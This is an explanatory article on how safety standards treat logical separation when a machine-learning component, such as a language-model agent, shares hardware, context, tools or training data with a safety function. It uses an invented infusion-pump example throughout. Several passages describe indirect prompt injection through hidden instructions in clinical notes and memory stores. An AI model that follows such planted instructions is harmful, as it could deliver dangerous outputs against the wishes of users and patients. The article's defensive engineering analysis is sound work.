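# When logical isolation counts as real separation for learned components

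## Learned components and the things they share

In safety engineering, segregation means any arrangement that keeps one part of a software system from harming another. It can be physical, with two programs on separate computers, or logical, with both on one computer whose operating system gives each its own memory and processor time. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices use both kinds, and safety standards allow both if the maker can show that the separation works. There is less agreement on how to show this when one of the parts is a machine-learning model, which may share much more than a processor with the other parts.

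In such an argument, an item is any part of the software treated as one unit. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), a guide from the European association of medical-device assessors, lists three ways one item can disrupt another: control flow (one item affects when or whether another runs), data flow (one item hands values to another) and shared resources such as processor time.

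### Why makers separate software

Older airliners had separate computers for functions such as the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management. A fault in the autothrottle tended to stay there, because the functions shared very little. But this design needed a lot of hardware. According to *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a large transport plane of the time could carry as many as 50 processors among its major functions, all of which needed space, power, cooling and maintenance. Moving several functions onto one computer removes much of this overhead, but a faulty function can then monopolise the processor, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to another function's actuators.

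*AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift in cars, from hundreds of small control units to a few powerful chips. On these chips, engine and brake control may run beside entertainment software and the perception programs that interpret camera images.

Sharing also changes how much work the maker must do. To certify a program, the maker must provide evidence in proportion to the harm that its failure could cause. If a trivial program can bring down a vital one, the maker has to build and test the trivial program as if it were vital too. According to Benz and colleagues, every safety function on a shared platform therefore counts as belonging to the highest integrity level unless the maker can guarantee independence. Similarly, the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that medical software falls into classes A to C, with C for software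 that could contribute to death or serious injury. The whole system takes the highest class of any of its components, and a component can be in a lower class only if the maker proves its independence.

Class C requires a documented detailed design, and a trained machine-learning model has little that corresponds to one, so segregation may be the only way to get such an item into the device. Rushby noticed a milder form of this problem in aircraft, where, without partitioning, the cost of top-level assurance discourages makers from adding helpful extras, such as messages that merely inform the pilot. Many learned components are extras of this sort. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes one that predicts where leaking gas will spread and reports this to the operators, while an independent conventional controller handles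 the emergency shutdown.

The Johner Institute warns manufacturers not to expect much saving from moving an item from class C to class B. It advises them to segregate in order to reduce risk, with less paperwork as a side benefit at most.

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for separation, under which a shared computer should stop faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which every function has its own processor and its own dedicated lines to the others. In his more workable version, software in one partition should behave and perform the same whatever the software in the other partitions does. A partition is a fixed share of memory, processor time and devices that belongs to one item. Rushby recognized that functions on an aircraft send each other data, so the rule has to permit the intended messages and exclude every other effect, but with a learned component an intended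 message may itself be dangerous.

### Weights, windows, memory and tools

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written rules. In a neural network, that behaviour is stored in the weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. In use, the weights normally stay fixed, and the computer combines them with each input to produce an output. An engineer can inspect every weight, but there is no line of code that handles a particular case.

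A language model is a network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another. The text it reads on a given occasion is its context. The context window is, strictly, the limit on the length of that text, though engineers often use the term for the text itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit for one current model, Claude Fable 5, as a million tokens. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Context windows*, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model trained on.

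An agent is a program built around such a model. Tirmazi and colleagues describe the loop that most agents run. The program sends the model standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies either with plain text or with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program runs the tool, which might read a file, execute a command or search the web. It then adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool request. The model only produces text, while ordinary software carries out the actions and can refuse to.

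Many agents also have a memory store, which Anthropic describes as notes that the agent writes to external storage and uses across sessions. These notes affect the model only when the agent loads them back into the context window.

When a long task outgrows the context window, the agent replaces its history with something shorter, usually a summary that the model itself writes. Whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in that session. Tirmazi and colleagues tested how much a commercial summarising service retains. They placed 15,000 items in the context, told the service that it would only be asked whether a given item was on the list, and then asked it those questions. Its error rate was close to that of random guessing and substantially worse than that of a Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for this job. Remembering a long list exactly is a harsh test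 for a summary, but a bulky laboratory report could plausibly cause a summary to omit an allergy on the first page of a patient's notes without anyone intending it.

### An invented example: the infusion pump

In this invented example, a bedside infusion pump delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein. One item, the dose proposer, is a language-model agent that reads the clinical notes and proposes a rate. A separate item, the limit checker, rejects any rate above the maximum for that drug, here 5 milligrams an hour. The motor runs only at a rate that the checker has passed.

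Suppose the notes call for 2.5 milligrams and the proposer suggests 25. The checker refuses, and the patient is safe. Now suppose the patient has failing kidneys and should receive 1 milligram, and the proposer suggests 4. The checker allows it, because 4 is below its limit of 5. Better separation would not help, since the checker has worked as designed. The pump's safety argument therefore establishes only that no rate above 5 reaches the patient, whatever the proposer suggests, provided the proposer cannot interfere with the checker.

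The Johner Institute discusses a similar case, in which one component calculates a radiation dose and another reviews the value before accepting it. The two are separate enough to protect against a wrong value, but not if the calculating component can send a value that crashes the reviewing one, for instance by overflowing the memory set aside to receive it.

### Four kinds of sharing

Hardware is a familiar thing that components share. A memory management unit, the circuit that controls which addresses a program may touch, can stop two items from accessing each other's data. But as Benz and colleagues point out, the items still share caches (small, fast memories close to the processor), the interconnect that carries data around the chip, and main memory, so the timing of each depends on the other. Some systems have less protection. *Jiao* (2026), a design for robots, notes that conventional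 robot software runs motor control, perception and the user interface in shared memory. One item can harm another by overwriting its data, or by using so much processor time or memory bandwidth that the other misses a deadline.

The context window and the memory store can be treated together because stored notes affect the model through the window. Harm spreads when text from one source changes what the model does with text from another, and the window has no built-in boundary to prevent this.

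Tools are the closest thing an agent has to a shared device. Harm spreads from one component to another when the first uses a tool to change a file, setting or service that the second depends on.

Unlike the other things that learned components share, training data is shared only before the components run. Sharing it causes harm when an error, a gap or a planted example in the data leaves two models wrong about the same cases.

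The pump can have any of these. Each variant in the table shows one main kind of sharing, though a real product would probably combine several.

| Pump variant | What the limit checker is | What it shares with the dose proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-computer pump | Written rules on their own processor | One dedicated line that carries the proposed rate; the power supply |
| One-chip pump | Written rules on the processor that also runs the proposer, here a small language model | Memory, caches, interconnect, processor time |
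| One-window pump | An instruction telling the proposer's own language model to check the rate against the limit | Context window and memory store, and with them the weights and the hardware |
| Common-tools pump | Written rules on their own processor, which look up the limit in a drug-library file | The file tool, through which the proposer can also write |
| Common-training pump | A second language model with its own processor and its own context window | Training data, and possibly an earlier model from which the maker derived both |

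It is debatable whether the one-window pump has two items at all. A diagram could show separate boxes for the proposer and the checker, but both would stand for the same weights reading the same text.

### Interference and common-cause failure

Two items can fail together in two ways, which need different remedies. In interference, a failure or action in one item causes the other to fail. In a common-cause failure, something outside the pair, or something they share, makes both fail. According to the safety certification company exida, "freedom from interference" in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, excludes only failures that cascade from one element to another and violate a safety goal. "Independence" also excludes common-cause failures that violate a safety goal, so two items can be free from interference without being independent.

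In the one-chip pump, the proposer could interfere with the checker by overwriting the stored limit, changing it from 5 to 50. The common-training pump can fail without interference. If both of its models learned from hospital records in which a clerical error had multiplied certain doses by ten, the proposer could suggest 25, the checker would classify 25 as normal, and the patient would receive it. Running the two models in different buildings would not prevent this.

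Suppose the proposer suggests a dangerous rate (A) once in a thousand cases, and the checker lets a dangerous rate through (B) once in a thousand cases. The chance of both is P(A) × P(B given A). If the failures are independent, P(B given A) is also one in a thousand, and the patient is in danger once in a million cases. If the checker shares half of the proposer's blind spots, P(B given A) is one in two, and the patient is in danger once in two thousand cases. Testing each item alone would give the same one-in-a-thousand result in both situations.

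Most separation mechanisms deal only with interference. Rushby wrote that partitioning does not protect a function from the failure of its own processor, which would affect it just as much on a dedicated computer. Protecting against that failure takes replicated hardware. Assessors therefore treat interference and common-cause failure separately. CASS (2023), a British scheme for assessing safety-related systems, publishes a checklist for the general standard IEC 61508. The checklist calls for evidence that safety and non-safety parts do not interfere and, as a separate item, a common-cause failure analysis.

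Some common causes matter less than others. A power cut stops both halves of the two-computer pump, and the patient loses pain relief until a nurse notices. It would be much worse if the pump ran at ten times the right rate. Rushby makes the same point about aircraft, where a malfunction is often more serious than a loss of function.

### Faults and attacks

A fault is an accident, such as a bug, a misreading or a typing error. In an attack, someone looks for a weak spot and can return to it. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026), which compares protection mechanisms on chips, calls for isolation that prevents both faults and vulnerabilities in a low-integrity component from compromising a high-integrity one. Faults and attacks require different evidence, though. If a harmful input turns up by chance once in ten million cases, a safety engineer may be able to accept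 it, but an attacker who finds that input can supply it every time.

Safety and security sometimes require different properties. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (2022) explains that, for safety, one partition's use of the hardware must not reduce what is available to another. For security, a partition must not even be able to detect whether another is using the resource. The two aims can also conflict. Rushby describes how security engineers add randomness to a system's timing to obscure any information that leaks through it. He considered this remedy worse than the problem for a safety partition, because it makes the timing less predictable.

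Faults and attacks can reach a language model by the same route. A nurse's mistake in the clinical notes and an outsider's instruction hidden there both reach the dose proposer as text. The hidden instruction is an indirect prompt injection if the model follows it against its user's wishes, and a memory store can carry either the instruction or the mistake into later sessions. In the two-computer pump, either can at worst produce a bad number, and the checker refuses any number above 5, provided that no input on the line can make it fail. In the one-window pump, the same text also reaches the model when it acts as the checker.

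## What safety standards accept as separation

The maker of an infusion pump would normally follow IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. All three standards allow logical separation and leave it to the maker to show that it is good enough. They differ in how precisely they define what the maker has to rule out.

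### IEC 62304: any mechanism that works

Clause 5.3.5 of the current IEC 62304, a 2006 text amended in 2015 (SIST, 2015), applies only to class C software. It requires the manufacturer to identify any segregation between software items that is necessary for risk control, and to state how the segregation will be made effective. A note gives separate processors with no shared resources as an example, and permits other means if the software architecture can ensure that they work.

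The note refers to annex B.4.3 for guidance. EclipseCon's *Modularity in Medical Software*, an abstract for a developers' conference talk, quotes the wording that the amendment added there. Segregation need not be physical, and it "includes any mechanism that prevents some software item from negatively affecting another". Whether it is adequate depends on the risks involved and on a rationale that the manufacturer must document. LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification*, a briefing from a testing-tool vendor, quotes the phrase almost identically. The EclipseCon abstract concludes that the standard leaves much room for interpretation.

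Read literally, "any mechanism" could include an instruction that tells the one-window pump's model to ignore commands in the clinical notes. But to satisfy the word "prevents", the manufacturer would need evidence that the instruction works on any text the model might read, including text written to defeat it.

A manufacturer could fairly easily call the proposer and the checker in that pump two software items. The amendment defines a software item as any identifiable part of a computer program, including control data, and lets the manufacturer decide how finely to divide the program, so a checking instruction stored as text might qualify. But the manufacturer would then have to state what stops the proposer's input from affecting the checker when the same weights process the same context window for both.

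### What assessors look for

Team-NB describes three levels of segregation. Physical segregation can mean separate processors, and logical segregation can mean separate memory allocation. Functional segregation can use a wrapper, a layer of code that stops the system from using component features that the maker does not want. In the pump, a wrapper could discard everything the proposer produces except a single number, so no tool request reaches a tool.

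Team-NB's example of functional segregation concerns bought-in software, which IEC 62304 calls software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. A commercial language model would almost certainly count as SOUP. According to Team-NB, the standard does not explicitly require manufacturers to segregate SOUP, but they must specify how it should work and verify that it does.

To make segregation testable, Team-NB suggests specifying four things:

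- Items unrelated to safety cannot modify safety-related data.
- Safety functions always run at the right time, whatever the other items do.
- Items unrelated to safety cannot modify the safety-related items themselves.
- Nothing can corrupt the parts of the execution environment that both sorts of item use, such as processor registers and memory access privileges.

The manufacturer then analyses the design and tests it, for instance by stressing a shared resource and checking that the class C items still work. For the analysis, Team-NB names two standard techniques, fault tree analysis, which works back from a harmful event to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from the failures of individual parts to their effects. Team-NB considers ordinary operating-system processes an appropriate way to separate class C items from the rest in most cases.

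All four checks make sense for the one-chip pump, where the proposer might overwrite the stored limit or use up the processor's time. They are much harder to apply to the one-window pump, where the limit and the clinical notes are text in the same window. A misleading note can change what the model concludes from the limit without altering the limit itself, so the design could pass the first check while the pump delivers an overdose.

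Whether separation suffices depends on the risk. In the Johner Institute's radiation example, separation protects against a wrong dose but not against a value that crashes the reviewing component. If that component were a language model, the manufacturer would also have to consider text that changes the model's judgement.

The institute applies the same reasoning to other software on a single processor. Boundaries within the programming language, such as packages and private variables, are hard to defend if the danger is a crash of the whole device. A separate process is probably enough if the danger is a deadlock, in which two tasks wait for each other forever, and the process can detect it and respond. The institute warns that a purely logical boundary can fail through the operating system or the memory, but it considers segregation on one processor conceivable if such failures do not create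 an unacceptable risk.

The institute also describes common mistakes. Some manufacturers draw boxes on a slide without arguing why they are separate. Developers sometimes add an unplanned connection between two components, which undoes the separation in the design. Evidence that the segregation survives a buffer overflow or a crashed runtime environment is regularly missing, because such failures are hard to simulate.

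### Lowering the class of a whole system

Segregating items within a system lets the manufacturer put some in a lower class than others. A different rule governs the class of the whole system, and the 2015 amendment changed it considerably. Under the 2006 edition, as Team-NB explained in 2013, only a hardware control could lower a system's class, and only by one step. A protective system that contained software did not count, and neither did user training or a doctor's review of the output.

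Under the amended clause 4.3, a software system's class depends on the risk that remains after controls outside the system. The SIST text lists hardware, an independent software system and health care procedures as examples of such controls. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the system belongs in class A, even if it would have been in class C without the controls. The Johner Institute's article on segregation still states that lowering the class of a whole system requires independent hardware, which fits the old rule better than the amended one.

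The maker of the two-computer pump could treat the proposer and the checker as two software systems, as the Johner Institute suggests for software on separate hardware. The proposer would stay in class C under the old rule because the checker is software, but the amended clause allows the maker to count the checker as an external control. The checker probably would not be enough, because it still allows 4 milligrams an hour for the patient with failing kidneys, who should receive 1. If that overdose could cause serious injury, the proposer stays in class C until the maker adds another control that makes the risk acceptable, such as a nurse who confirms each rate.

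The checker itself would not benefit from the new rule. Team-NB explains that a protective system takes the class of the risk it controls, which here is class C. A simple comparison against a stored number can easily meet the class C requirements, but using a language model as the checker would raise the problem of detailed design again.

A low error rate would not lower the proposer's class either. When manufacturers classify software, the standard requires them to assume that it fails with a probability of 1. The Johner Institute says they often misunderstand this rule. They can consider probability when they judge the remaining risk, but they cannot argue that a model belongs in class A because it is wrong only once in a thousand cases.

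### ISO 26262: interference and independence

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, the strictest. Its central term for separation is freedom from interference. *Freedom From Memory Interference*, a paper from the automotive software tool vendor TASKING, quotes the definition as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could breach a safety requirement. An element can be hardware, software or a combination of them.

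The standard specifies three types of interference:

- **Timing and execution.** A fault in one element blocks another from running. A watchdog, which monitors whether software runs on time, usually detects this.
- **Memory.** One element accesses or changes code or data that belongs to another. A memory protection unit in the hardware detects the violation, and software then tries to restart everything in the offending partition.
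- **Exchange of information.** Messages between elements go missing, repeat, arrive late or appear when they should not, or something blocks the channel.

These communication errors concern how a message is delivered. A clinical note with a hidden instruction can arrive once, on time and unaltered, and still mislead the model that reads it. The general definition of cascading failure covers this case, because it includes any failure in one element that causes another to fail, whatever the route. But the usual remedies for faulty messages, such as sequence numbers and checksums, would not catch it.

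If elements with different ASILs share a system, the maker must develop each one to the highest of those ASILs unless there is evidence that it cannot interfere with elements above its own level. TASKING gives the example of an electronic control unit with 150 software components, of which 14 are safety-relevant at ASIL B. Without evidence that the other 136 cannot interfere with those 14, they would have to meet ASIL B too.

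A maker may use partitions to provide the evidence. The partitions must then share resources without interfering with one another, and the maker must verify the partitioning during integration and testing. For ASIL D, dedicated hardware features or an equivalent must support the partitioning. The software that implements the partitioning must meet at least the highest ASIL of any requirement assigned to the partitions.

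The last of these rules is a serious obstacle for the one-window design. If an instruction in the prompt separates the checker from the clinical notes, the language model has to carry out that separation. The model is then part of the partitioning software and must itself meet the highest ASIL, which the maker wanted to avoid. A small operating-system kernel can realistically meet such a requirement, and researchers have mathematically proved the separation for some kernels.

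TASKING also describes two practical limits. Automotive hardware supports only about one partition for every ten software elements, so makers put many elements of the same ASIL in one partition, where nothing protects them from each other. Partitioning is also hard to test because its requirements tend to be negative, such as that one partition must never modify another's memory unless the configuration allows it. A test of the protection mechanism shows whether it catches violations, but not whether the software is free of them.

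Freedom from interference rules out only cascading failures. Independence is a stronger property because it also rules out common-cause failures. Manufacturers need independence for ASIL decomposition, in which they divide a safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each element to a lower ASIL than that of the original requirement.

Shared training data therefore falls under independence. In the pump example with shared training data, the two models could be completely free from interference and still not be independent. A carmaker with two such models could not use the second to justify a lower ASIL for the first without evidence about their shared errors, however well the hardware separated them.

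exida points out one trap in the vocabulary. In a passage of part 9 of the standard, "interference" means only a cascading failure from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. "Freedom from interference" ignores these levels. Two elements at the same ASIL can therefore lack freedom from interference even though there is no "interference" between them in the narrower sense.

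### IEC 61508: space, time and failure rates

The main rule on software separation in IEC 61508 is clause 7.4.2.9 of part 3. If software implements safety functions at different safety integrity levels, the maker must treat all of it as belonging to the highest level, unless the design shows adequate independence between the functions. One way to show this is to achieve independence in both space and time, so that no item can change another's data or code, make it miss its deadlines or deprive it of processor time. The other is to show that any violation of independence is under control. The maker must document the justification in either case.

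The second option can be useful when perfect separation isn't achievable. In the one-chip pump, the checker could keep two copies of the limit and stop the motor if they ever differ. The proposer might still corrupt one copy, but the patient would only lose pain relief until a nurse responded. This works because the pump has a safe state and a reliable way to detect the violation. A language model that has followed a hidden instruction may produce an ordinary-looking answer, leaving the rest of the system nothing to detect.

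Annex F of part 3 describes techniques for keeping software elements apart on a single computer. Techniques for separation in space include hardware memory protection, an operating system that gives each element its own process and virtual memory, and code analysis to find stray references to another element's memory. Techniques for separation in time include fixed schedules with a time slice for each element, strict priorities, and time fences that stop an element when it overruns.

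The annex also says that a higher-integrity element should accept data from a lower-integrity one only if it can verify that the data are good enough, and that one-way messages are preferable to shared memory. Verification is easier for the limit checker, which receives one number and compares it with another, than for an element that receives free text. Ordinary code can confirm that a clinical note has the right length and format, but not that its contents won't distort a language model's judgement.

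The safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each has a target for dangerous failures of the whole safety function. For functions that have to act at most once a year, the standard sets the target as a probability of failure on demand. For the rest, it uses a failure rate per hour.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
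|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

There is no fixed conversion between these levels and the medical classes. Team-NB writes that only a risk analysis of the particular system can relate them. The numbers are still useful because they show how little testing alone can establish.

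If a component fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁷, the upper limit for SIL 3, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5% at that rate. That takes about 3/λ hours, or 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand pumps would have to run for nearly three and a half years with no change to the model, and the result would hold only for inputs like those in the trial, not for inputs chosen by an attacker.

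The standard quantifies random hardware failures, but for design errors in ordinary software it prescribes development and verification techniques, which become stricter at higher safety levels. Many of these techniques, such as reviewing the code against a detailed design, have no obvious equivalent for a neural network's weights. Developers therefore have a reason to place the learned component outside the safety function, but the safety argument then depends on the separation between the two.

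### Rushby's gold standard, demonstration and proof

Rushby's gold standard for aircraft comes from a research report and is not itself a regulation. It compares a shared computer with an ideal system of separate processors and dedicated lines, and he divides it into spatial and temporal requirements. The spatial requirement is that software in one partition must not be able to change another's code or private data, or command its private devices. The temporal requirement is that it must not be able to affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how quickly and regularly that partition gets access.

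Rushby's version of separation is stricter than the medical standard, IEC 62304, which lets a manufacturer accept an effect between two items if the resulting risk is acceptable. Rushby's version allows no such effects, so it is much closer to a claim that someone could try to prove mathematically.

The safety standards generally accept less than proof. Under IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the consolidated text of IEC 62304, an assessor, who may come from inside or outside the company, determines compliance by inspecting the required documents, including the risk management file, and assessing the manufacturer's processes. Team-NB uses the word "prove" for segregation, by which it means a combination of design measures, failure analysis and tests under foreseeable conditions.

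These texts therefore call for a documented demonstration in proportion to the risk, which is usually weaker than a mathematical proof. A proof shows that a property holds in every state a formal model of the system can reach. Even if ten thousand tests fail to make the proposer overwrite the limit, another might succeed. A proof could rule this out, as long as the real machine behaves like the model. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at its higher levels, so a maker can include a proof in the demonstration.

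A demonstration has to cover more than a proof does. Even if someone proved that the proposer can never write to the memory that holds the limit, the patient would still be in danger if an engineer had entered 50 there instead of 5. The maker also has to justify the proof's assumptions, such as that the memory protection unit works and that the engineers configured it correctly.

None of these standards requires a proof about a learned component before it can share a computer with a safety function. But the documented rationale must explain why the separation works. Tests in which the model did not follow hidden instructions are weak evidence if the manufacturer cannot explain why it would ignore the next one.

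### Where learned components stand

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 hardly mentions artificial intelligence. It lists AI-based fault correction among its software techniques and recommends against using it above SIL 1. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI in much more detail. It contains no requirements, but it offers a vocabulary for deciding how existing safety standards apply to AI.

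The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Makers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but makers can identify other methods that give enough assurance. For class III, no adequate set of methods is available. A short decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in class I. A large language model would be hard to place in class I or II if its maker relied on its free-text judgement for safety.

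A separate scale classifies AI by whether it is part of a safety function, helps engineers develop one, or plays no part in one. AI that plays no part in the safety function is at usage level C if it can still affect that function indirectly, and at usage level D if sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour prevent this.

Level C is probably a better fit than level D for the dose proposer in the two-computer pump, because every dangerous rate the proposer suggests is a demand on the checker. If a software update makes the proposer ten times as likely to suggest one, the checker has to act ten times as often, and any weakness in the checker matters ten times as much. Perfect separation of memory and processor time would not change this.

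ISO and IEC are developing these ideas in TS 22440, a technical specification meant to add requirements to the guidance. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 also uses AI technology classes. For medical devices, ISO/TS 24971-2:2026 gives guidance on applying the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. IEC 62304 already requires manufacturers to follow ISO 14971, so they can use the new guidance in their rationale for segregation, but it does not change clause 5.3.5 of IEC 62304.

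Assessors can also raise the subject under clause 5.1.12 of the 2015 text of IEC 62304. It requires manufacturers of class B and C software to have a procedure for identifying the kinds of defect that their chosen programming technology may introduce, and for documenting evidence that these do not contribute to unacceptable risk. The drafters were presumably thinking of defects such as memory errors, but an assessor could reasonably argue that the procedure should also cover indirect prompt injection in any device that contains a language model.

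A full revision is some way off. The committee withdrew an earlier draft of the second edition around the end of 2021. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received nearly 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and planned to issue another committee draft within weeks. The institute did not expect a final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, although the IEC forecast October 2028. According to EclipseCon, drafts of the revision also treat segregation as a security measure that stops malicious content from spreading between software units. Until a new edition appears, manufacturers who put a language model in a medical device have to justify its separation under the 2015 wording.

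## Proofs about separation kernels and hypervisors

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and decides which memory and devices each other program can use. When two items share a processor, their separation depends on the kernel, and a bug in it can undo every other precaution. Most makers look for such bugs by testing. For a few small kernels, researchers have instead proved mathematically that the separation holds, with a computer checking each step of the proof.

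### Separate machines on one processor

The idea of a separation kernel comes from military computer security. Around 1980, secure kernels often enforced one rule for a whole system: information could flow from a lower classification to a higher one, but never back. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) argued that this rule did not fit ordinary tasks. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for a printer, has to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files. But it can't delete a lower-classified file after printing it, because the rule treats deletion as a downward flow of information. Designers solved this by exempting the spooler from the rule.

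Every exempt program joins the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the separation to hold. Rushby complained that nobody knew what to prove about a kernel combined with its exempt programs. One of his examples was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages from a highly classified system to a less classified one after an officer approved them. Its kernel forbade all flow in that direction, so exempt programs had to do the device's main job, and verifying them took far more resources than the developers had planned.

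Rushby proposed that designers first imagine the system as separate machines, each with one task, joined by a few wires. Some of these machines, such as a file server, would enforce security rules suited to their own task. The others would not need to be trusted, because they could affect the rest of the system only through the wires. The designers would then move all the machines onto one processor, under what Rushby called a separation kernel, which gives each machine the environment it would have had on its own. The kernel contains no security policy, and its only function is to keep the partitions apart except for the declared channels.

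He illustrated this with a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts the computer's data. Data passes from a "red" component on the computer's side, through an encryption unit, to a "black" component on the network's side. The network must be able to read packet headers, so the two components exchange these over a second channel that bypasses the encryption. A bug or a hidden malicious function in the red software could send secret data through this bypass.

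The red software was too large to verify, so Rushby placed a censor on the bypass. The censor is a small program that checks whether each message looks like a legitimate exchange of headers. Red can reach black only through the encryption unit or the censor. If each component has its own machine, the censor is the only security-critical software, but on a shared processor the kernel is security-critical too.

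Even with the censor, red could encode a secret in its choice of well-formed headers and leak it through the bypass. Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor could reduce the capacity for illicit communication to an acceptable level.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern, England, had already built a kernel of this kind for the PDP-11/34, a small computer of the time. The kernel occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Each partition had a fixed area of memory and its own devices, and it kept the processor until it yielded. Rushby did not count a partition's failure to yield as a security problem, because the whole system served a single function, but he did call it a reliability issue. In a pump it would be a safety issue, because a proposer stuck in a loop would prevent the checker from running.

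### Noninterference

To prove that a kernel separates two partitions, researchers need a precise definition of separation. The usual one is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Suppose two parties, A and B, share a machine. A history h is a list of the actions that the two have taken, in order. Let view_B(h) be everything B can observe after history h, and let delete_A(h) be the same history without A's actions. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible history h,

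view_B(h) = view_B(delete_A(h)).

In other words, B sees exactly what it would have seen if A had never done anything.

In a toy system, A keeps a number a and B keeps a number b, both starting at 0. Each has one action, which adds 1 to its own number, and B can observe only b. After the history "A adds, B adds, A adds, B adds", B observes 2. Without A's actions, the history is "B adds, B adds", and B still observes 2.

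This has to hold for infinitely many histories, so they can't all be checked one at a time. It is enough to prove, for single steps, that A's action never changes b and that the effect of B's action on b depends only on b. Then b has the same value in the full history and the shortened one after every step. Proofs about real kernels use this technique on a much larger scale.

We can now add a channel from A to B, a mailbox that starts at 0. A can copy a into the mailbox, and B can copy the mailbox into b. After A adds, A sends, and B receives, B observes 1. Without A's actions, B would observe 0. Noninterference from A to B therefore fails, as it should, because the designer wanted A to be able to send B a number. Noninterference from B to A still holds, since nothing B does changes a or the mailbox.

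The designer still has to show that the mailbox is the only path from A to B. Rushby's solution was to "cut the wire" by replacing the mailbox with two unconnected ones, so that A writes to the first and B reads from the second. B then reads 0 whatever A does, and noninterference should hold again. But if the kernel does not clear a processor register when it switches from A to B, and B can read A's number there, B's view still depends on A's actions, so the proof fails and reveals the leak.

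Rushby's conditions for a real kernel, which he called proof of separability, apply the same idea. Each partition's view of the shared machine should match a private machine of its own. When the kernel carries out an operation for red, red's view must change as it would on red's private machine, and black's view must not change. Four further conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. One is that another partition's device cannot change red's view. Earlier verification methods could not handle interrupts, the signals devices send to make the processor stop and respond.

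The encryption device needs a more flexible definition, intransitive noninterference, because red is allowed to affect black through the censor. Under this definition, a policy lists which partitions may directly affect which others. Red may affect the censor and the censor may affect black, but red may not affect black directly. A proof therefore has to show that red affects black only through the censor, but not that the censor works correctly.

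### The seL4 proofs

The best-known proofs of this kind concern seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full control of the processor, while file systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. seL4 can act as a separation kernel or as a hypervisor, software that runs several operating systems on one machine and keeps them apart.

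The central proof is of functional correctness. It shows that the kernel's code, written in the language C, does what a formal specification describes and nothing else. Among other things, this rules out crashes from bad memory addresses and buffer overflows. But a kernel could follow a bad specification perfectly, so the researchers also proved three security properties, which the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* defines as follows:

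- **Integrity.** A program cannot modify data without authorisation.
- **Availability.** A program cannot interfere with another's access to its resources.
- **Confidentiality.** A program cannot learn information from another without authorisation.

For an infusion pump, integrity is the most important of these, because it stops the dose proposer from changing the checker's stored limit. Availability matters too, and seL4 achieves it for memory through an unusual design. According to Heiser, the kernel never allocates memory from a common pool. If a program requests a kernel operation that needs memory, it must supply that memory from its own share, so it can't use up another program's.

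Confidentiality is a form of noninterference and was the hardest of the three to prove. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, gave the first such theorem for the code of a general-purpose kernel. Their version compares two possible states of the machine, s and s′, and asks what happens one step later, when the machine is in t or t′. For every partition p, it states that

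if s and s′ look the same to p and to the scheduler, and also to the running partition whenever the policy lets that partition affect p, then t and t′ look the same to p.

In a single step, partition p can therefore learn only from itself, the scheduler and a running partition that has permission to affect it. Under the theorem, p can still learn that another partition has run. To prevent this from becoming a channel, the researchers fixed the order and length of the partitions' turns in advance, so that no partition could influence the schedule.

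Functional correctness alone does not guarantee confidentiality. Suppose a specification lets the kernel set a visible bit to either 0 or 1. Code that copies a secret bit into the visible bit satisfies the specification but leaks the secret. Murray and colleagues therefore used a form of noninterference that forbids such open choices where a program could see the result. A security proof about the specification then also applies to the code.

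The reported figures for the three main proofs show how the work was distributed. At the time, the code had 8,830 lines and its specification had 4,970.

| Proof | Completed | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 2009 | About 150,000 | About 6 people over 4 years |
| Integrity | 2011 | 10,149 | About 2.5 full-time staff over 4 months |
| Confidentiality | 2013 | 27,756 | About 2.5 full-time staff over 21 months |

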